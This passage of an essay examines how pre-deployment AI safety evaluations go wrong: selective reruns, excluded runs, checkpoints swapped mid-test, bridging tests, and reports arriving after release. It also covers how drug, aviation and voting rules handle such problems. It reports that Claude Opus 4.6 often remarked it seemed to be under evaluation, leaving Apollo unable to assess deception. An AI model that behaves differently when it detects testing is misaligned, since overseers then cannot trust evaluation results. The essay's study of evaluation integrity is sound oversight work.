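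Changes to a test also make new results hard to compare with old ones. When METR moved to *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026, it expanded its set of tasks and replaced the software that ran them. OpenAI cites this as an example of good practice, because METR announced the change and retested models on the new version. Correcting a calculation takes less work, because it requires no new runs, only a recalculation for every model in the comparison. In March 2026, METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* with a fix that lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which would reduce an estimate of five hours to four.

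### Runs that crash or come back empty

Some runs crash, time out or return nothing, and the team has to decide whether to count them as failures, exclude them or rerun them. Khurdi counts a run once the request has reached the model. In one batch, the company hosting the model returned an error on all 16 attempts, so none counted. This rule is sensible because a model cannot cause a failure that happens before it receives the request. Later crashes are harder to classify because the model's own actions may have caused them. For example, an agent might fill up the disk of a target machine, which arguably counts as failing the task.

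Khurdi's registration also said that if more than 20 per cent of the runs for one model on one task ended in errors, the result was invalid and the runs had to be repeated. Two results exceeded this limit, with error rates of 56 and 38 per cent, and Khurdi repeated neither. A third, with an error rate of 31 per cent, was not repeated either, but it came from an exploratory part of the study that the rule did not cover. Excluding the first two would have raised the rate from 0.575 to 0.625 and strengthened the paper's main claim that one clean run proves little, so Khurdi calls keeping them the conservative choice. That is a fair defence against the charge of dropping inconvenient data, but the rule required a rerun, and excluding the two results does not show what a clean rerun would have produced.

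The handling of empty replies reversed one result in *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), a study of medical advice. The study put 60 clinical scenarios to six models. Most scenarios came in pairs, in which a patient and a doctor each presented the same case. The study scored each reply from 0 to 4 by how much important information it left out. GPT-5.2 sometimes returned no text. The registered plan excluded empty replies, but the analysis as run gave them a 4, the worst score.

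With the empty replies included, GPT-5.2 appeared to leave out more when a doctor asked, by 0.52 points. Without them, it left out more when a patient asked, by 0.41 points, in line with the other five models. The direction changed because 17 of the 18 empty replies in this comparison went to doctors. A separate test checked whether each model's typical reply left out a substantial amount. All six models met that standard in the analysis as run, but only GPT-5.2 missed it under the registered plan (p = 0.08). That plan also averaged the scores for each scenario first, so the empty replies may not fully explain this second change.

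Gringras reports both versions and includes a table that compares the registered analysis for each hypothesis with the one actually used. Either treatment of the empty replies is defensible. A doctor who gets a blank reply has received no help, so a score of 4 describes the service accurately. However, 85 of the 86 empty replies in the full experiment had used up the limit of 2,048 tokens, which suggests that the limit caused them, not the model's unwillingness to answer. If so, raising the limit and rerunning the scenarios would have been most informative. All the models would need the higher limit, because the original limit also affected replies that were not empty. In the paper's opening example, four of Claude Opus 4.6's five replies to the doctor broke off mid-sentence.

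### Rerunning an unwelcome result

Suppose the cyber test ends on time with 12 successes and nobody finds a fault, but the developer says the model got lucky and asks for another run. Agreeing to this would introduce the same bias as repairing a harness only after high scores, even though a score of 12 could be luck, because nobody asks for another run when the score is 8.

A model with a true success rate of 20 per cent, exactly at the threshold, has a 44 per cent chance of scoring below ten on a single run. Suppose the developer may ask for up to two reruns after any score of ten or more, and the report gives the first score below ten. The model then avoids stronger safeguards unless all three runs reach ten, so its chance of avoiding them is 1 − (1 − 0.44)³, or about 83 per cent. The table compares this practice with two policies that fix the number of runs at three, so that nobody decides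 when to stop.

| True success rate | One run | Rerun up to twice, keep the first score below ten | Three runs, use the middle score | Three runs, use the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 93% | over 99% | 99% | 80% |
| 20% | 44% | 83% | 42% | 9% |
| 25% | 16% | 42% | 7% | under 1% |
| 30% | 4% | 12% | under 1% | under 1% |

*Chance that the reported score falls below ten out of 50.*

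Selective reruns are most harmful for models at or just above the threshold. A model that solves a quarter of all tasks should get stronger safeguards, but with two optional reruns it avoids them 42 per cent of the time. Using the median of three scores produces fewer errors than a single run for every model in the table that is clearly above or below the threshold. Using the highest score almost never misses a dangerous model, but it imposes stronger safeguards on a fifth of models whose true success rate is only 12 per cent.

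These figures assume that every attempt is independent, and the effect is smaller if the model tends to solve the same tasks each time. Models do vary from run to run, sometimes widely. When Otterson had the same model write tests for the same software five times, the tests caught 69, 168, 50, 62 and 65 of 255 defects. Khurdi gave Claude Opus 4.6 one task 32 times, and it damaged the database in five of those attempts. No model in Khurdi's study did damage on all its attempts at any one task.

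More runs are good if the team decides on the number beforehand and reports them all. The developer in the example could pay for three full runs from the start. If it asks for another run only after seeing a result of 12, the evaluator can still agree, but the 12 has to stay in the report and count towards the decision.

### What drug makers may and may not retest

Drug manufacturers test samples from each batch against set limits, such as on the amount of active ingredient in a tablet. They may have to discard a batch that fails, so they too have been tempted for decades to retest until it passes. In *United States v. Barr Laboratories* (1993), a federal court in New Jersey rejected this practice. The court accepted that a failing result can come from a laboratory mistake rather than a bad batch, but it required the company to investigate and look for a mistake before setting the result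 aside.

The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2006, revised 2022) sets out a procedure for handling drug test results that fall outside specification. The analyst and a supervisor first check the instruments, the calculations and how the method was carried out, if possible before throwing away the prepared samples. If they find a clear laboratory error, they discard the result and replace it with the result of a retest. If they find none, the investigation widens to the manufacturing process. The laboratory may then retest, preferably with a different analyst, up to a limit set in advance in its written procedures. If nobody finds a cause, the original failure stays on the record, and the company's quality unit must weigh it with any passing results when deciding whether to release the batch.

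The FDA wants an analyst who knows that something has gone wrong, for example because some of the sample spilled, to stop the test at once. Staff should not finish a faulty test to see the result and then decide whether the error mattered.

Nearly all of this would work for an AI evaluation. In the cyber test, instead of prepared samples, the team would save the logs and the target machines as the model left them until someone had investigated any disputed result. A score of 12 would stand unless the team found a specific fault that could have produced false successes. An engineer who noticed a broken harness halfway through would pause the run without waiting for the final score.

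The drug rules need one important change for AI tests, however. They concentrate on failing results because manufacturers would like to get rid of those. In an AI test, a low score lets the developer release the model without further safeguards, and most faults produce low scores. Evaluators who investigated only scores of ten or more would miss the more dangerous kind of error. They should check low scores just as thoroughly, and do the same checks every time, before anyone knows which side of the threshold the model is on.

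Some variation between runs is normal when an AI model is retested, and evaluators can use it to judge how reliably the model can do the task. In a drug laboratory, a chemist who measures the same well-mixed sample twice expects nearly the same answer, so a large gap suggests an error. Additional runs are therefore less suspicious for an AI model than for a drug sample, as long as none of them replaces an earlier one.

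### Who has to agree to a change

Clinical trials have the strictest rules on changing a protocol. Under the American regulation 21 CFR 312.30, the company or institution responsible for a drug trial must submit a change to the FDA and get an ethics board's approval before making it if the change significantly affects participants' safety or, in all but the earliest trials, the study's scope or scientific quality. Trial staff can remove an immediate hazard first and notify the FDA and the board afterwards. The international guideline on clinical trials, *ICH E6(R3)* (2025), has a similar exception.

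The FDA's rule for laboratory studies, 21 CFR 58.120, is less strict because the study director can sign off on a protocol change without the agreement of anyone outside the laboratory.

The exception for hazards applies directly to AI testing, as in the earlier example of target machines with an open connection to other people's computers. Full board approval is a poorer fit. An ethics board mainly protects trial participants, and most AI evaluations have none. A committee that meets once a month is also too slow for a team with ten working days. The laboratory rule is fast enough, but it leaves the decision with the person running the study, who has often seen the score and may want a particular result.

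A reasonable compromise is to name one person outside the testing team who can approve or reject a change within an hour or two. The team would send this person a description of the fault, the proposed repair and a list of the tasks to rerun, but not the score so far. Any change that could affect a task's result would need this person's approval. The team could make other changes, such as clarifying a label in a report, and simply log them. Hiding the score from the approver matters most for decisions about scoring and excluded runs, because the team can often work out in advance which choice will put the model above or below the threshold.

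## What happens when the model changes during testing?

An evaluator can put its own tasks, harness and scoring under change control, but the developer decides which model the evaluator connects to. In the ten-day test, the developer replaces the checkpoint on day six, while the 50 tasks are still running. The evaluator may have no power to refuse, in which case it can only decide what to do with the results it already has.

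Outside evaluators often test a different version of the model from the one the public later gets. Developers share an earlier checkpoint because training can continue until shortly before release, and waiting for the finished model would delay the launch or leave evaluators very little time. Safeguards also tend to come late. Developers train the model to refuse some requests and run separate filters that block dangerous requests and replies, and they can keep adjusting the filters after training ends. The released service may also differ in other ways, such as how long the model can reason, which tools it has, or which standing instructions (the system prompt) it receives before each conversation.

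Even a small difference in the service can affect a test. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, the connection it used did not let it request several replies at once. METR's harness therefore used more tokens for each action, and METR raised the limit to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had used until then.

Some differences between the tested and deployed versions are deliberate. An evaluator needs a version without safeguards to find out what a model could do for someone who had got past them. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, tries to get snapshots as close as possible to the version the developer will deploy, and also asks for versions without filters or safety training. In its published principles, it commits to disclosing which configurations it had for each evaluation.

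### What evaluators received, and when

Dates for these exchanges are scattered across system cards and evaluators' reports. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects many of them, but it cautions that an AI model did the research, with only spot checks by miclchen. According to this list, METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. OpenAI therefore had four weeks to change the model, but the list does not record how the July checkpoint differed from the released version.

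METR's chronology for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is much more informative. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second should be considered final. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. METR states that it collected its results after the bug notice, except where it clearly refers to an early checkpoint. It does not explain what the bug was or how much the scores changed, but readers can tell which results the bug could have affected.

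METR also read the early checkpoint's failed runs to look for broken tasks, and it gave both the early and final checkpoints two long programming tasks that people had to score by hand. The early checkpoint made three attempts at each task and the final one made two, and all ten failed. Reporting the two versions together is reasonable here because their results were the same and METR states how many attempts each made.

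SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. It ran its benchmarks only on the more recent one, while three of its biologists spent about 22 hours questioning both. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April, two weeks after SecureBio's access ended. SecureBio labels its scores "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2" and compares them with other models' scores, but not with those of the released GPT-5.5. The biological content filters were off during the test, so SecureBio draws no clear conclusion about how reliably the deployed model would refuse.

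With the filters off, the checkpoint still had its trained refusals, and it wholly or partly refused 23 per cent of attempts at a task about getting DNA orders past suppliers' screening. For the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio also received a "railfree" version, which had neither the filters nor the trained refusals. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the launch candidate refused the DNA task outright, while the railfree version set a new high score on it. Testing only the launch candidate would not have measured that ability.

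SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and reports results for the one it was told was the representative launch candidate. METR, which tested the same model, describes its version only as the final checkpoint. SecureBio tested the safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group on 26 June 2026. The model refused 66 per cent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90 per cent. Testing finished safeguards is more realistic than testing unfinished ones, but this test came too late to inform the first release.

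Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026, Apollo Research received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January, and gave no formal assessment (a later section explains why). The UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the institute later confirmed its findings "appear to be representative" of both its main test snapshot and the final model. Confirmation from the evaluator is better than none, but the card does not describe what was compared, so a reader cannot tell how large a change the institute would have noticed.

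Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, follows the same pattern. It includes cyberattack tests that the UK institute ran on early checkpoints, and tests of Anthropic's cyber safeguards on an earlier snapshot. Anthropic argues that safeguards generally work equally well across snapshots and is confident that the results represent the final model. That is plausible for filters that run separately from the model, but less plausible for refusals that depend on training. Anthropic does not include a comparison of the earlier snapshot and the final model alongside this claim.

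### Restart, bridge or report the old result

When the new checkpoint arrives on the morning of day six, the evaluator can start again. The run and the steps after it take six days, so the work would end on day eleven. Tuning the harness for the new checkpoint would take two more days and move the end to day thirteen. Without that tuning, the harness may suit the old checkpoint better and make the new one look weaker than it is.

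The evaluator can instead finish the old run and report how many tasks the checkpoint solved, when the evaluator received it, and that the evaluator did not test the later version. Such a report is most useful when the score is high. If the threshold is ten tasks and the old checkpoint solved 14, the developer would need a good reason to believe that later training had removed the ability, whereas if it solved 6, later training could have taken the new checkpoint past the threshold. Whatever the evaluator chooses, it should not add together successes from different checkpoints, because the total would not be an accurate score for either one.

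Anthropic made use of this difference between high and low scores in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6. It tested several snapshots, with and without safety training, and its final assessment of dangerous capabilities counted scores from any of them. Anthropic had noticed that some snapshots did better on chemical and biological tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests. A later snapshot is therefore not necessarily stronger in every area, and comparing snapshots on biology questions may not reveal a change in hacking ability.

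Counting the highest score makes the evaluator more likely to err on the side of caution, by overestimating the model's capability. Suppose the threshold is ten successes and the evaluator gives two equally capable checkpoints a full run each. If their true success rate is 20 per cent, a single run has a 44 per cent chance of falling below the threshold, but the chance that both do is only about 20 per cent. If the true rate is 12 per cent, the chance of reaching the threshold by luck rises from about 7 per cent with one run to about 14 per cent with two.

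The remaining option is a bridging test, a smaller test on the new checkpoint to judge whether the old results still hold. Its size should depend on what changed. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators and suggests that the lowest might be enough for a minor update. At that level the evaluator can query the model but learns little about how the developer made it, so it would have to take the developer's word that the update was minor, which is what a bridging test is meant to check. The evaluator needs to know at least whether the new checkpoint had more training, and on what.

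### How much a bridging test can show

Suppose the evaluator runs 50 tasks on each of the two checkpoints, and each solves about 20 per cent of them. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or 8 percentage points. The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 times as large, about 16 points.

If the old checkpoint solved 8 tasks and the new one 10, the success rate rose by 4 percentage points, but the interval for that change runs from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 19. The evaluator could truthfully report no significant difference even if the new checkpoint succeeded twice as often as the old one. With only 20 tasks per checkpoint, the margin of error grows to about 25 points.

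To reduce the margin to 5 points, the evaluator would need 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.96 / 0.05)² tasks, or about 490 per checkpoint. Few teams have that many good cyber tasks, and a bridging test of that size would be almost ten times as large as the test whose results it was supposed to preserve.

Giving both checkpoints the same tasks can make the comparison much more reliable. Tasks range from easy to nearly impossible, so if each checkpoint gets a different selection, one may do better only because its tasks were easier. METR makes a similar point about its own estimates, whose errors are highly correlated between models because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. When METR dropped seven faulty tasks, the estimates for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both rose by about 28 per cent, so the comparison between them hardly changed.

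When both checkpoints are tested on the same tasks, the margin of error for the difference between their success rates depends on how often their results differ. If their overall rates are about equal, the margin is roughly 1.96 × √(d / n), where n is the number of tasks and d is the share of tasks that exactly one checkpoint solves.

| Share of tasks with different results | Margin with 50 tasks | Tasks needed for a margin of 5 points |
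|---|---|---|
| 32% | 16 points | about 490 |
| 20% | 12 points | about 310 |
| 10% | 9 points | about 150 |

The top row shows what the evaluator would see if every task were equally hard, with a 20 per cent chance of success on each attempt. Testing both checkpoints on the same tasks gains nothing in that case. The gain comes from tasks that both checkpoints reliably solve or reliably fail. An evaluator can estimate the gain beforehand by running the old checkpoint twice on the same tasks and counting how many results differ between the runs.

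These formulas become unreliable when very few results differ. If five of the 50 tasks change and the new checkpoint does better on all five, an exact test gives p = 0.0625, the same value as for Otterson's five defects against none. If six change and it does better on all six, p = 0.031, so at least six results must change before any outcome can be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

Repeating the tasks also narrows the margin. Ten attempts at each of the 50 tasks make 500 attempts per checkpoint and give a margin of about 5 points or less. This shows only whether the new checkpoint does better on these particular 50 tasks, but that may be the right comparison for a bridging test. A handful of attempts is too few. The UK institute found that its early version of Claude Opus 5 completed one simulated network attack in 8 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere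 from 44 to 97 per cent. A substantial change could easily go undetected in another ten attempts on the final model.

Giving both checkpoints the same tasks is simplest when the old run is complete, because the evaluator can compare its results with the new ones. If the service or the harness changed along with the checkpoint, the evaluator has to rerun the old checkpoint under the new conditions to separate the effects of those changes, and the developer may already have withdrawn it. Charnock and colleagues argue for continued access to the same model after newer versions replace it, because others need it to repeat a test. Evaluators also need that access for a bridging test. Giving the new checkpoint only the tasks that the old one failed would save time but inflate its score, just as rerunning only the failures does after a harness repair.

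The closer a checkpoint's score is to the threshold, the more precise the bridging test must be. A checkpoint that solved 2 of 50 tasks would have to improve by 16 percentage points to reach the threshold of ten. If its successor also solves 2, the margin of error on the change is about 8 to 10 points, depending on the formula, so the test can rule out a 16-point improvement. A checkpoint that solved 9 tasks needs only one more, and no bridging test of practical size can rule that out. In that case, the evaluator should give the new checkpoint a full run or advise the developer to add the stronger safeguards anyway. The protocol can state from the start how large an increase would trigger a full run, so that nobody chooses the figure after seeing both scores.

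### Freezing the model, as aviation does

American aviation rules restrict changes to an aircraft before official testing. Under 14 CFR 21.33, a manufacturer seeking approval for a new aircraft design must first check that the materials, parts, manufacturing processes and assembly of the aircraft it will present for testing match that design. Once the manufacturer has shown that the aircraft conforms, it may not change the aircraft before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tests it unless the FAA authorises the change. A companion rule, 14 CFR 21.53, requires a written statement of conformity.

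An AI developer could follow the same order. It would state in writing which checkpoint, safeguards and settings it was submitting, then leave them unchanged until the evaluator had finished. In November 2025, four days after receiving a checkpoint, METR learned that it was final. Under the aviation rule, the developer would have declared this before testing began. Authorised changes should still be possible, so that a developer that finds a dangerous fault on day three can repair it. The developer would ask the evaluator, who could then plan a restart or a bridging test instead of discovering the change halfway through a run.

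The comparison is limited because an inspector can measure a wing part against a drawing, but no such specification exists for a model's weights (the numbers that training produces). A developer can show that the model it tests is the one it later releases, but it cannot show that the model was built correctly, as an inspector can for a wing part.

### What a hash can prove about a remote model

Voting machines raise a similar problem, because officials need to know whether the installed software is the version that was certified. Under the US Election Assistance Commission's voluntary federal certification programme, an accredited laboratory tests the voting system, and the certified software comes from a controlled build of the source code the laboratory reviewed. The programme keeps hashes of the resulting files, which local officials can compare with hashes of the files on their own machines.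 If the hashes match, the installed files are almost certainly the certified ones. A match does not show that the software is free of faults or that officials have set up the ballot correctly.

The method works because the officials have the machine in front of them. When a model runs on the developer's servers, the evaluator never holds the file. The developer can compute a hash of the weights on day one and again on release day, and give both to the evaluator. Unless someone independent can inspect the servers, matching hashes show only that the developer sent the same string twice. The exchange still has some value because it commits the developer to a precise claim that an auditor with access could check later.

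Even a hash checked by an auditor would cover only the weights, which are just part of what was tested. The same weights can perform very differently in another harness. METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about 2 hours 40 minutes with its own harness and less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex harness, though the two sets of tasks were not quite identical. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in a near-final system prompt made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests on its consumer website better than it did without a system prompt. Changing the harness or the system prompt would not alter a hash of the weights. A developer that stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save money will change the hash completely, even if the model behaves almost as before.

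The evaluator needs to identify the whole test configuration. It can hash its own tasks and harness, and the system prompt if the developer discloses it. It needs the developer to provide dated version identifiers for the weights, filters and hidden service settings, and to promise to report any change to them. Readers can then see which parts the evaluator verified and which parts it relied on the developer to report.

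One product name can cover more than one version of a model. In August 2026, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex and ChatGPT Work. It tells the two apart by month of release. OpenAI repeated its assessment for the August version, which it treats as highly capable in both cybersecurity and biology and chemistry, and kept the same safeguards as before. SecureBio and METR had published their results on GPT-5.6 Sol that summer, before the update, so anyone who applies those results to the August version is assuming that they still hold.

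## What happens when a step is late, skipped or out of order?

A test can lose its value when steps are done late or out of order, even if the model, tasks and scoring rule stay the same. Suppose the ten-day team loses its second day to an outage. To catch up, it starts the run before checking the target machines and moves the checks to day nine. It then sends its report two days after the developer meets to decide on release. The team has completed every step in the protocol, but too late for the checks to prevent a faulty run or for the report to be used at the meeting.

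Many steps can safely be reordered. For example, staff can run the 50 tasks in any order if each starts on a freshly reset machine, and they can read the transcripts in any order. The steps in this table do depend on order.

| Step | Should come before | What can go wrong otherwise | Can the team repair it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the scoring rules | Anyone sees results | The team picks the rule that gives the answer it wants | Partly, by reporting the score under each plausible rule |
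| Tuning the harness | The final run | The harness fits the test tasks by luck | Yes, with tasks nobody has used |
| Checking the environment | Any run | Faulty machines spoil the results, or the model reaches real systems | Bad results, yes; damage outside the test, no |
| Reporting the findings | The release decision | The developer decides without them | Only if it can still withdraw or restrict the model |

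A late check of the environment can also be hard to interpret. If a flag is missing on day nine, it may have been missing from the start, or the model may have deleted it. The team can tell which happened only if it saved a copy of each machine before the run.

### What a second run can repair

Repeating a step works when the team can restore the conditions it had before the mistake, for example by resetting a machine, reloading a harness or, if the developer cooperates, reconnecting to the same checkpoint. The team can't restore those conditions if the mistake revealed a score or made an answer public.

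Suppose the solutions to five of the 50 tasks appeared on a public website, the developer's training data included them, and the model now solves those five every time. If it has a 12 per cent chance of solving each of the other 45, it will reach the threshold of ten solved tasks about 64 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent without the leak. The team needs new tasks, because more runs on the same ones would only measure the inflated score more precisely.

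Seeing results early causes harm when it affects what people decide next. Suppose the team checks the score after 25 of the 50 tasks. If the model has solved fewer than five, which is below the same 20 per cent threshold, the team stops and reports that score. Otherwise it runs the remaining tasks. A model that solves a quarter of such tasks on average would score below the threshold about 16 per cent of the time in a full run, but about 27 per cent of the time with the early check. Researchers running clinical trials often plan early looks and set stricter limits for stopping, which controls the overall error rate. An unplanned look does no harm if nobody acts on it, but readers have to trust the team that nobody did.

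### Two studies that broke their own sequence

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) set a stopping rule in *Frontier Lag* but did not meet it. They examined 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models, to measure how far the tested models lagged behind the best ones available at the time. An AI model extracted details from each paper, including the main model tested. As a check, two people labelled a sample by hand, and the plan required their agreement on the main model to reach a kappa of at least 0.80. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

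The check gave 0.896, so the extraction went ahead. Gringras and Salahshoor now put the figure at 0.681, which should have stopped the extraction. They changed the coding to match their registered rule but did not repeat the two-person validation that the plan required before any further extraction. They also did not enforce another halt, which applied if three AI models agreed exactly on a field less than 80 per cent of the time. The three agreed 79.2 per cent of the time on the main model.

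Repeating the step can still fix most of this because the papers have not changed. Two new coders could label a fresh sample and, if they disagreed too often, Gringras and Salahshoor could clarify the definition and run the extraction again. Until someone does this, every result that depends on identifying the main model is less certain than the plan intended. That includes the headline finding that the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability. There was little doubt that they would find a lag, since no model can be ahead of the best one available, and Gringras and Salahshoor concede that their test for it was close to a tautology. The size of the lag is more informative, but it already ranged from 3.83 to 14.84 points depending on how long before publication they assumed the tests were run when a paper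 gave no test date.

The missed halt has less effect on their estimate that 52.5 per cent of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general, because that estimate depends on a different field. But the estimate has a separate procedural fault. The plan called for an independent third reviewer to settle disagreements between the two coders, but an AI model settled them under the direction of one of the coders. Using either coder's labels alone gives 50.2 or 58.6 per cent, so roughly half of abstracts still make such claims.

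A mistake in timing is harder to repair when it reveals results too early. In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, Marincat (2026) trained 60 small AI systems to solve arithmetic problems. Each system makes four calls in sequence to one language model, and each call passes a learned message to the next. In some systems each call could read only its own part of the problem, while in others it could read everything. Marincat compared how well the two kinds handled unfamiliar combinations of familiar operations. Marincat planned to run the main evaluation only after all 60 systems had finished training, but the software evaluated each one as soon as it was ready. As a result, 59 of the 60 evaluations ran before the last system had finished training, and Marincat saw summaries of the results.

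The program that compiles the results then stopped because the pre-run manifest wrongly listed 1,224 cases for one diagnostic test, while the evaluation had produced 2,448. Marincat filed a correction and started the program that delivers the verdict 33 seconds later. Anyone can check this correction, although changing a plan after seeing results is normally suspicious. The test covers 12 operations, 3 positions, 17 starting values and 4 phrasings, which makes 2,448 cases, and the original number included only 2 phrasings. The manifest's case count served only as a consistency check and did not affect any score.

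Marincat can still claim a large effect. The systems with restricted reading did better in all 12 matched pairs, at both levels of difficulty, and the smallest advantage was 39 percentage points, compared with the 20 the plan required. Marincat had fixed the number of systems, the analysis and the pass mark before training began, and evaluated only the final version of each system, so there was little left to adjust in response to early results. Marincat reports no such adjustment but accepts that the planned protection failed. It claims only to have met the numerical criteria, not to have followed the protocol flawlessly. Some records of the checks on the rented computers are also missing, so an outsider cannot confirm the whole account.

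Researchers could train another 60 systems and enforce the embargo this time, but evaluators can rarely repeat a release test, because they may not have another 50 unseen tasks and the developer may not want to delay the launch.

### Departures from Anthropic's own policy

Developers have published little about how often they depart from their own procedures. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in 2023. A year later, in October 2024, Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* gave an early account of a small number of cases in which the company had not met the policy's full requirements. Anthropic had finished one set of evaluations three days late. The policy was unclear about how and where to record changes to its provisional "placeholder" evaluations. In some tests, Anthropic might have got slightly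 better performance from the model with standard techniques, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

Anthropic judged that all of these cases posed minimal risk because it had used the three extra days to improve the evaluations, the replacement tests were more accurate than the placeholders, and the models were still far enough from the thresholds. The argument about the delay is reasonable, because finishing a test can make up for its lateness if nothing dangerous happened in the meantime. Weak elicitation is more worrying because it lowers the score. The argument about it therefore depends entirely on how far the models were from the thresholds, and the announcement gives no scores.

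In the placeholder case, the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes a statement by Anthropic that it had replaced the autonomy tasks specified in its policy, but that the policy was ambiguous and could be read as also requiring an update. Under that reading, the replacement was a deviation, even if the new tasks were better. Anthropic resolved the ambiguity in the next version of the policy.

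The company concluded that its policy should be more flexible and that it should track compliance better. Flexibility can be sensible when a rule is badly designed, but it also reduces the number of reportable departures even if nobody behaves differently. Fewer departures are therefore weak evidence of better discipline unless the rules stayed the same.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, staff can report suspected noncompliance anonymously or by name. They can choose among several recipients, including the executive responsible for the policy and at least one executive who does not report to that person. Anthropic undertakes to investigate promptly, document its findings, protect people who report from retaliation and update its board every quarter, including on reports it could not substantiate. If it substantiates a report that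 involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly, but it "may" tell the public. About once a year, it will commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not of whether the resulting decisions were good. Anthropic had published its separate policy on noncompliance reports and retaliation by 18 December 2025, when AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) appeared.

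The current policy also orders some steps differently from a conventional release gate. In 2024 Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* how the older policy matched capability levels to the mitigations they would require. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model, and publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model it uses only internally, the analysis may follow up to 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic then reviews whether the decision to use the model was reasonable. When an outside review is required, Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of sending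 it to the board and asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes to complete future outside reviews before the board's own review, but until then the reviewers' comments may come too late to influence the board.

Anthropic also has to report notable departures from the safeguards it describes in its Risk Reports. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company disclosed that failure partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gap. A trust that oversees the company can demand an outside review of its Risk Reports but had not done so, according to TNW. TNW also found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic's longer public list of failures therefore does not show that it breaks its rules more often than its competitors.

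### Releases that come before the report

Testing sometimes continues after a launch. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, but outside testers had access to versions of it from early March until late June, according to miclchen's list of testing timelines. Anything they found in the last six weeks came too late to influence the original release, though it could still have led OpenAI to change the safeguards. SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, which took place after that model's limited release, could have done the same.

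In other cases the developer tested first but reported late. OpenAI released its deep research tool to some paying users on 2 February 2025 and published the system card on 25 February. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 and published its model card on 16 April. Both companies said they had tested for safety before release, and a late report does not show otherwise. But for about three weeks after each release, the public could not read the evidence for the system's safety, and outside experts had no chance to point out a weak test before the launch.

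### Twenty business days

Short access to a model makes other procedural problems worse, because a team with no spare days has to skip something when a step overruns. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, says the same period is often necessary for substantially new systems. In its own estimates, the UK AI Security Institute similarly allowed two to four weeks in total for its standard tier of testing.

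The periods that miclchen found for outside evaluators are mostly much shorter:

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks of work, with access starting four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | access seven days before release |
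| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The four weeks for GPT-5 come closest to the norm. They contained 20 business days, although it is unclear whether METR's access lasted until the launch. The other periods fall short, and the ten-day test allows only half the recommended time. These evaluations may not be typical, because the list covers only those whose length somebody published. The norm also allows exceptions, and an evaluator could reasonably repeat a finished set of tests on a slightly updated model in a few days. But an evaluator can have less time than the stated period if the developer replaces the checkpoint partway through.

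Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it decided that it did not have enough time. It received its first checkpoint on a Saturday, 12 days before Anthropic released the model on 5 February 2026. That left at most eight working days, and Apollo has indicated that its actual testing period was shorter. According to Anthropic's system card, the model often remarked during early tests that it seemed to be under evaluation. Apollo therefore doubted that, without substantial further experiments, the tests would reveal much about how the model behaved outside evaluations. It expected those experiments to take significant time.

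If Apollo had run its usual tests and reported little deception, readers might have taken this as a good result when the model had simply recognised the test. Apollo avoided that by declining to give an assessment. But this did not delay the release, and it gives developers an incentive to allow too little time, since they may then receive no assessment instead of a bad one. Readers and the person deciding on release should treat a missing assessment as missing evidence.

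### The oxygen tank on Apollo 13

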